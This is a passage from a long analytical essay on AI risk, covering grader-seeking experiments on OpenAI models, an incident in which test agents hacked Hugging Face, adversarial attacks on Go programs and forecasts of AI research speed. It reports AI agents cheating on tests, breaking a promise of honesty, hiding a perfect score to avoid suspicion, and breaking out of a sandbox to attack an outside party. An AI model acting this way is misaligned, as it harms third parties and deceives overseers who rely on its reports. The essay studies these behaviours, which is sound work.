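Omohundro expected machines to remove their own inconsistencies until they behaved like ideal maximisers. Grace replies that a confused machine may repair itself in a confused way. For example, it might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to like them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but we would need to observe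 real systems to learn how quickly they become consistent.

The way training works gives her some support. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, or "reward". The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, argued in 2022 that the resulting system does not in general pursue reward. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its habits of noticing and picking up rubbish, but the robot may never come to want reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an odd habit of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, it silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated questions, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator. Nobody intended this, but it was a quirk and not part of a plan by the model.

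### Services or agents

Eric Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services as an alternative to a single superintelligent agent. One service might translate documents, another design a chip and another check the design for faults. Each could be superhuman at its task, but it would deliver its result and stop. People would decide which services to use and how to combine them. Drexler thinks services could automate AI research too, so rapid improvement wouldn't require a machine with long-term goals of its own.

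The main objection is that customers want agents. An agent also works out what needs doing next, which people who use services still have to do themselves. Grace describes the appeal of goal-directed systems in this way. Competition between companies adds to the demand, because waiting for people to approve each step takes time.

Grace also saw market pressure in the other direction. If strongly goal-directed machines tend to do things their users didn't want, users will pay for less goal-directed ones, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She added that the market would still produce machines that are more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

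Her essay also considers that this pressure might be weak, in which case most demand would be for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That was a reasonable possibility in 2022, but the leading companies have since put enormous effort into agents.

This doesn't settle how long the agents' goals will last. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that superintelligence can't come without long-term goals, as noted in a review of their book in *The Argument*, an online magazine. MIRI supports part of this assumption by arguing that finishing a long task takes persistence. But an agent can persist at a task without caring about the world after the task is over. A contractor can spend three years on a bridge, overcome every obstacle and then lose interest in it. A machine that worked like this could still do harm during its task, but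 it would have much less reason to prepare for a time when nobody could stop it.

### Models that please their grader

During training, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts. Developers use the grader to reward the model for doing what they and its users intend, but the model might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves identically to one that does what people intend, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

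In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

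The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's taste and the users' taste. In early trials, they described only one party's taste, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because a model could copy the description.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at improving ability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the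 conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

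| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise are the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it. Changing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled these odds for the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 for the later one.

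The later version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't corrupt an honest model. The 9% is more revealing because it shows that the model's honesty depended on who was scoring it. The model usually broke its promise, but it would keep it once it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, even though the leadership supposedly preferred the opposite.

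This is good evidence that training can produce something developers didn't intend, but weaker evidence about the models people use, since OpenAI normally adds safety training. Højmark and colleagues do mention signs of the same tendency elsewhere. The evaluation organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

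The experiment also can't show why a model pleases its grader. The model might treat approval as an end in itself, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal from further training. Once grading stopped, a model protecting another goal would no longer have a reason to behave well, and nobody knows what a model that sought approval for its own sake would do. A model that cared only about a high score would give no weight to human welfare, so its goal would be indifferent in the full sense.

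### Why varied training might make this worse

Turner's point about habits leaves open why a model would ever start reasoning about its grader. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, offers a simple mathematical answer. In *Physics of RL*, a model's expected score on one kind of task is

q × R + (1 − q) × L

where q is the chance that it reasons about how to get reward, R is its average score when it does, and L is its average score when it relies on skills specific to that task. Training raises q as long as R is greater than L. But L also rises with practice. If it catches up quickly, reasoning about reward stops being an advantage while it is still rare.

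Training on varied tasks can favor general habits over task-specific skills, because specific skills may not transfer. If a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice on one kind of task, the skills for that task get 1,000 rounds of improvement. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 very different tasks, each set of specific skills gets only ten. The habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful on all 100 tasks, so it can still improve in all 1,000 rounds. The rarer this habit is at the start, the more variety is needed before it overtakes the task-specific skills.

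The post lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many kinds of task but has nothing to do with seeking reward. This is an important limit on the argument, because variety in tasks favours anything that transfers well, including the general reasoning developers hope for, and the post's model doesn't show which general habit will become dominant.

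Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) presents a more general framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked the framework against real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

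If this is right, training on more varied tasks, a standard remedy for unintended goals, could backfire. In a well-known experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been there. Developers can correct such a mistake by moving the coin around, so that running to the right no longer earns a reward. But a reward-seeking model would also look for the coin wherever the developers put it, as long as the grader rewarded finding it. More varied tasks wouldn't reveal that the model was seeking reward, and might strengthen that tendency.

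There is some evidence that the effect isn't general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect. But the o3 result might also reflect something peculiar to OpenAI's training run, which outsiders can't examine as they can Olmo's.

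### What carries over to new situations

An unintended tendency matters more if it spreads beyond the tasks that produced it. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on programming tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference shifted the model's behaviour towards that preference by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after it. The trained model also followed the grader on harmless matters of style, so it had apparently learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

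In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, training that rewarded blatant cheating led models to misbehave on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model is then less likely to learn to defy instructions, though it may still learn other unwanted things.

Good tendencies can spread too. OpenAI trained a model on realistic situations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and its behaviour improved on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The training improved the model's behaviour on subjects it hadn't covered and made the model harder to push into a bad persona. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data wasn't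 good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

These experiments are consistent with each other, because in each one the model learned something more general than the behaviour that earned the reward. Rewarding honesty in realistic situations can make a model more honest elsewhere, and rewarding cheating can make it more inclined to cheat. This is encouraging when developers can reliably tell honest work from cheating, but much less so when a task is too difficult for the grader to tell them apart.

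Grace is optimistic that the errors will be small. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one component out of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. She compares this to arguing that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a program trained on many photographs rarely does. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, its goals could differ from a person's about as much as two people's goals differ from each other.

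The comparison with face generators is a good reply to the old idea that programmers would write down an AI's values by hand. But a face generator only has to produce typical faces, while an agent searches for actions that score well, and an intensive search is likely to find cases where the measure of success is wrong. Grace also allows for a worse problem, in which a model understands its situation and only pretends to share its makers' goals. Its actual goals could then differ from theirs by almost any amount.

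### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were taking a computer security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack inside a closed test environment. The task was impossible for a few hundred of the roughly 1,200 agents, according to the newsletter EHO Musings. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they cooperated to attack Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test.

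The earliest activity dates from May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI seems to have discovered only several days later that its own agents were responsible. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security failure. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* blamed models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Early reports suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR investigated and found that they were mainly trying to learn how they were being scored. The incident therefore looks a lot like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues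 measured, though here the agents acted on it outside the laboratory.

Some observers consider the word "rogue" misleading. *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't* reports safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's objection that such language wrongly attributes agency to a machine when the real causes were bad incentives and a badly built test. It also relays a distinction between misaligned means and misaligned ends. The agents used forbidden methods to pursue the task OpenAI had given them, but as far as anyone knows, they pursued no other goal during the days they were loose.

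Astral Codex Ten accepts several mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had relaxed some of the model's usual restrictions for the test. But the blog still considers the behavior misalignment, because the paperclip machine also does what someone told it to do. Nobody had to give that machine an evil goal, and its owner objects only to the results.

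The incident does show literal pursuit of a task. A human contractor given an impossible assignment would normally say so, because people understand unwritten limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation. Giving agents an acceptable way to report failure might prevent many similar incidents, which supports Khlaaf's view that much of the fault lay in the test.

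Whether the agents were also indifferent to the people they affected is harder to establish. Suppose an agent values passing at 100 points and expects a break-in to raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The expected gain is 20 points. If the break-in would do 50 points of harm to others, and the agent gives that harm a weight of w, it goes ahead whenever

20 > 50w

which means whenever w is below 0.4. An agent with no concern for others would break in, but so would one with a weight of 0.3. An agent that took Hugging Face's computers for part of the exercise might see no harm at all and break in whatever its weight.

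The break-in therefore suggests that the agents' concern for outsiders was too weak to restrain them, not that they had none. This isn't very reassuring, because a machine with an open-ended aim might leave people nothing even if it gave their needs considerable weight.

Ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain every case of this kind. In a separate test at Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to have. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues quote this from Anthropic's own report. The model evidently knew that its makers would object, but it didn't care enough to stop cheating and used that knowledge only to hide what it had done.

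The Hugging Face incident shows literal pursuit of a task with too little regard for others. That is enough to do damage, but it doesn't show a lasting goal, which the paperclip machine would also need. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test may have no goal beyond that test, and so no reason to accumulate power for later.

### Whether any evidence could count against the fear

Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, argues that the case for AI doom can't be falsified and so gives nobody a reason to believe it. People who fear extinction can treat a model's misbehavior as confirmation, and if a model behaves well, they can say that it is still too weak to rebel or is only pretending.

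The charge is fair against anyone who reasons this way, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training tends to give capable models dangerous unintended goals. If it does, an incident like the one at Hugging Face has a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If it doesn't, the chance is 60%, since bad tests and careless companies could also cause one. After the incident, the probability of dangerous goals rises to

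(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

Without an incident, the same method would have lowered the probability to 20%. Anyone who treats the incident as evidence for the danger has to accept that years without one would have been evidence against it. The incident raises the probability only from 50% to 60%, because it was fairly likely on either view.

Nobody can safely test the whole claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but MIRI has a partial defence because researchers are already testing one of its premises, the claim about training. Højmark and colleagues could have found that later versions of o3 followed the grader no more than earlier ones did. On Olmo 3, vigji found no such effect. vigji's results should lower, at least slightly, the confidence of anyone who expects reinforcement learning in general to produce reward-seeking.

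Much ordinary evidence also supports the critics. Companies train models to be helpful and polite, and in most conversations they are. Good traits learned in training have carried over to new situations at least sometimes. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently only trying to complete their test. MIRI reasonably replies that a weak machine's good behaviour is poor evidence about a powerful one, but the critics can say the same about a weak machine's bad behaviour, since engineers may fix whatever makes a model cheat clumsily in a laboratory.

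Researchers could repeat the o3 experiment on several generations of finished models, after their normal safety training. If those models kept their promises whatever they had learned about the grader, and went on doing so as their training became longer and more varied, it would be much harder to maintain that training produces the wrong goals by default. That ought to reassure people who fear indifferent goals. The models might still have recognised that they were being tested. This does happen when researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt, and GPT-5.5 once chose the users' style because it recognised such a test. Højmark and colleagues put the information into the models' training partly to avoid this problem, though they can't rule out every other way the training documents might bias a model.

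An aim that persisted from one task to another would be strong evidence against the critics' view. Suppose a released model repeatedly accepted a lower score on its current task to gain something useful only later, such as protection from being retrained. Eagerness to pass a test couldn't explain behaviour that lowered the model's score, and a mere habit would be unlikely to adapt to each new situation. Drexler's hope for capable systems without long-term goals would also look much less realistic if such aims appeared in models that developers had trained only on short, separate tasks.

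Results from a single model can't settle this question. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the organisation now prioritises studying how behaviour changes as training grows, because tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. Apollo wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. The o3 experiment is relevant to the first question because it left out safety training, but it can't show whether safety training would have removed the model's preference for its grader or only taught the model when to hide it.

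## Does superhuman skill in some fields lead to general superintelligence?

The harm a machine with unintended goals could do depends partly on how broad its abilities are. By late 2026, AI had helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, but leading models still did badly at some work that ordinary professionals manage. Their skill is real, since the proofs are correct, but they are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense because they don't greatly outdo people in nearly every field. Schneider's term "savant" probably describes them best, although they can do vastly more things than Deep Blue could.

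A savant AI might become a general superintelligence if whatever made it good at mathematics also made it good at diplomacy. Even if it was hopeless at diplomacy, it might be good enough at AI research to design a successor with broader skills. The evidence that skill transfers between fields in this way is weak so far, so the answer depends largely on how good machines are at AI research.

### Mathematics

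In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive and said he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of the problems solved in his lifetime. But he noticed that for nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved, the answer was a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general claim.

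Gowers doubted that models have a special talent for finding counterexamples. Models know an enormous amount of mathematics, and they work fast enough to try many ideas that a person would reject as unpromising. This helps with some ways of finding an example, such as running through a stock of standard ones. Other methods depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. For instance, a mathematician might start with a guess that probably won't work, find out why it fails, and use that to make a better guess.

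He called this judgement a "nose", and it matters because it reduces the number of paths to search. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps and each step offers ten plausible moves, which makes 10¹², or a trillion, paths to try. A mathematician who can rule out all but two moves at each step has only 2¹², or 4,096. Making a machine without that judgement a million times faster lets it handle only six more steps in the same time.

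When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often report that it had reduced the problem to a narrower one, which sounds promising "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress". He wasn't sure how models would improve at this, because published proofs leave out the dead ends, but he expected them to succeed, probably quite soon. He would be confident that they had if a model produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had thought of trying.

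The pattern he had noticed didn't last long. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried) and settle special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples.

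Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after developing it with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all of the function's infinitely many "nontrivial" zeros lie on a single line. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations behind Lean certified it the next day. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of another long-standing conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

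The Riemann hypothesis is a general theorem, so no single example could have proved it. Models' best theorems no longer fall short of their best counterexamples, but Gowers's explanation may hold up better than that pattern did. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI's advances in mathematics are generally either counterexamples or new uses of existing techniques that experts didn't know about or hadn't thought to use. One of OpenAI's October papers came closer to the Riemann hypothesis than anyone had before, and it describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

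It is harder to say whether the Riemann proof passes Gowers's test. The proof first appeared as code, with no paper for people to read, and a surprising idea is difficult to spot in 17 million lines. According to VentureBeat, people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in such work, so Alpöge may have partly steered this proof. If so, he may have supplied the nose. If he didn't, either Claude has one or a nose matters less in mathematics than Gowers thought.

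### Where leading models are weaker

Even within mathematics, AI helps with some tasks much more than others. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight reports that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, yet makes dynomight only about 50% more productive at "doing math" overall. Both can be true if AI makes about a third of the work almost instant and doesn't speed up the rest, because 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. The rest includes thinking of theorems worth proving and making the argument clear.

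AI models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, whose reviewers had rejected AI agents' open-ended research papers, said he wasn't surprised.

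A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both fields, and computers can check answers in both. If skill carried over easily, the acceleration should have been widespread, but Epoch AI cautions that it may not have reached tasks that are harder to check.

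### Whether tests measure the right thing

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine thinking. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an August podcast from Quanta Magazine, she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Tests designed for people may therefore give misleading results for machines. A person who passes a law exam can usually advise a client, because they use the same understanding for both. A machine might pass in some other way and be unable to do the rest of a lawyer's work.

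Mitchell's cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans failed. He had been watching for tiny, unintended movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which can't explain how they reached an answer either. Psychologists often change one detail of a task at a time to find out what the subject is responding to.

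Mitchell's warning applies well to exams and to chatbots that seem wise, but less well to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew how to prove it, so no questioner could have hinted at the answer. A program checked the proof, so persuasive writing couldn't have made a wrong one pass. A model may have found the proof in a very inhuman way, but it did find it. Her argument still rules out treating a proof as evidence of the other skills a human mathematician would have. Bundy gave a similar warning about programs that win at Go.

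### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A machine can also have gaps within the field in which it is superhuman. KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. Human amateurs could easily beat this second program. It won against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

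People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned it and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play, according to the Financial Times' *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023). The trick also worked on other leading Go programs.

Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

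- training the program on positions that contain such rings
- training it against one new attacker after another
- replacing its neural network with one of a different design

Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea that a ring can be in danger, which human players pick up quickly.

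Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a fault, since the rules are simple, it is always clear who won, and the defenders knew what kind of trick to expect. A model that writes software, advises patients and controls robots has many more places where a gap could go unnoticed. But the attackers had the advantage of practising against a copy of the program that didn't learn from its defeats. The blind spot shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would make. It doesn't show that KataGo's skill was fake, since the program remained superhuman against anyone who didn't know the trick.

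### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express AI's abilities in human terms. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it after timing skilled people on a set of tasks and giving models the same tasks. The method assumes that a model's odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (H/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, H is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the odds fall. When t equals H, the odds are even.

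In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

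A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for three days, because it fails half of such tasks. If β is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, a 27-hour horizon works out like this:

| Chance of success required | Longest task the model can take on |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.75 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

Other researchers have checked these numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and could be 2.3 times higher or lower if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI.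 Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but the best models are now well past that range.

The bigger doubt is whether horizons on test tasks apply to real work. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, an account of how its researchers use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's real research, about a ninth of METR's top figure. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex tasks in programming the software that runs models.

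Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a success rate of 80%. Horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work were improving as fast as performance on the tests, it would be only 18 months behind. A lag that short would offer little reassurance about an explosion, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

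### Whether AI research is one of the few fields

A savant could set off an intelligence explosion without being skilled at work in general, as long as it does AI research superbly. Much of that research resembles the tasks at which models already excel, because a computer can check the results of writing a training program, running it and measuring the outcome. Choosing which experiment to run is more like choosing which path to follow in a proof, so Gowers's "nose", which AI forecasters call "research taste", matters here too.

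A machine can make up for poor judgment about which ideas to try by trying more of them, but only where each attempt is cheap. On average, a success costs the price of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If a machine's ideas work one time in a thousand, a success costs $1,000 in mathematics if each test costs $1, but $10 million in research on how to train models if each test costs $10,000. A researcher whose ideas about training work one time in 20 would need only $200,000 per success. Brute force that produces impressive results in mathematics could therefore be far too expensive in AI research, except where researchers can test ideas on very small models first.

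Measurements inside companies show how this works out in practice. METR was given unusual access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from getting faster still, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

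Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

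OpenAI's own account is more cautious. In September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)). OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

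### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines that arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its happening before 2029.

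Their reasoning starts from METR's estimates. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone has made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. They then used several methods to turn present trends into a date:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
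| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they don't independently confirm each other, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The group doesn't know why its model was so far off. A model that missed by that much over three months may miss again, in either direction. The group also had doubts about relying on time horizons, warning in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any would.

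In the November forecast, the group also gives a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. This would require superhuman AI researchers to produce superhuman lawyers, managers and negotiators within months. They might do this by inventing methods that learn much more from much less experience. If they only refine today's methods, which depend heavily on checkable answers, progress will probably stay fastest in mathematics and programming. So the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is better supported than the forecast of general superintelligence soon afterwards.

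### Telling a broad system from an uneven one

High scores in many fields can't show that a system is broad, because its developers may have trained it separately for each one. A better test would be to choose a field that didn't exist when training ended, such as a new game or the law of an invented country, and compare how much practice the machine and a capable person need to become good at it. A broad system would need about as little as the person, or less. A savant with a thousand specialities might be just as useful most of the time but fail in a new field. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suggests that today's models are closer to the savant.

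Average scores are also a poor guide to how a system behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. If it makes a disastrous mistake in one situation in a million, a thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. But an attacker who knows the situation can bring it about every time, as Pelrine did with KataGo. Testers should therefore spend months searching for weaknesses, let the developers repair them, and then search again. A system that had learned the general idea behind its mistakes would hold up against the new attacks, which none of the defended Go programs did.

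The third thing to look for is useful work without human direction. Models have become much better at this. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, reports that models can now solve some difficult problems, including ones she had tried and failed to solve, from a single prompt that names the problem and tells the model to keep trying. But a person still chose each problem. A stricter test would give a system a budget and a year to find questions worth answering, then have experts compare its results with those of a human team with the same resources. METR's request for new evaluations was a small version of this test, and the models failed it completely.

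Today's systems therefore look uneven on all three counts, though this assessment could be out of date within a few months. The unevenness doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a model with poor research taste can work for people whose taste is excellent. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace of progress this way. The models would need to work without those people only later, when further progress would depend on what they could achieve on their own.

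## Would an indifferent superintelligence defeat humanity and leave no one alive?

A superintelligence with indifferent goals would kill everyone only if it could take control of the world, tried to, and then did something people couldn't survive. Writers on both sides often treat these three conditions as one, but a machine might never attempt a takeover, might attempt one and fail, or might succeed and leave people alive.

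*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that they leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Experiments on training bear on the first question. The third concerns whether people would see a conflict coming.

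### Whether it could take control

To defeat humanity, a machine would need what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The winner could set up what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A machine could do catastrophic harm with a smaller advantage, for example by destroying civilisation along with the data centres it runs on.

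Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances to those of a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army. In their book's main story, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself beyond its company's control, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

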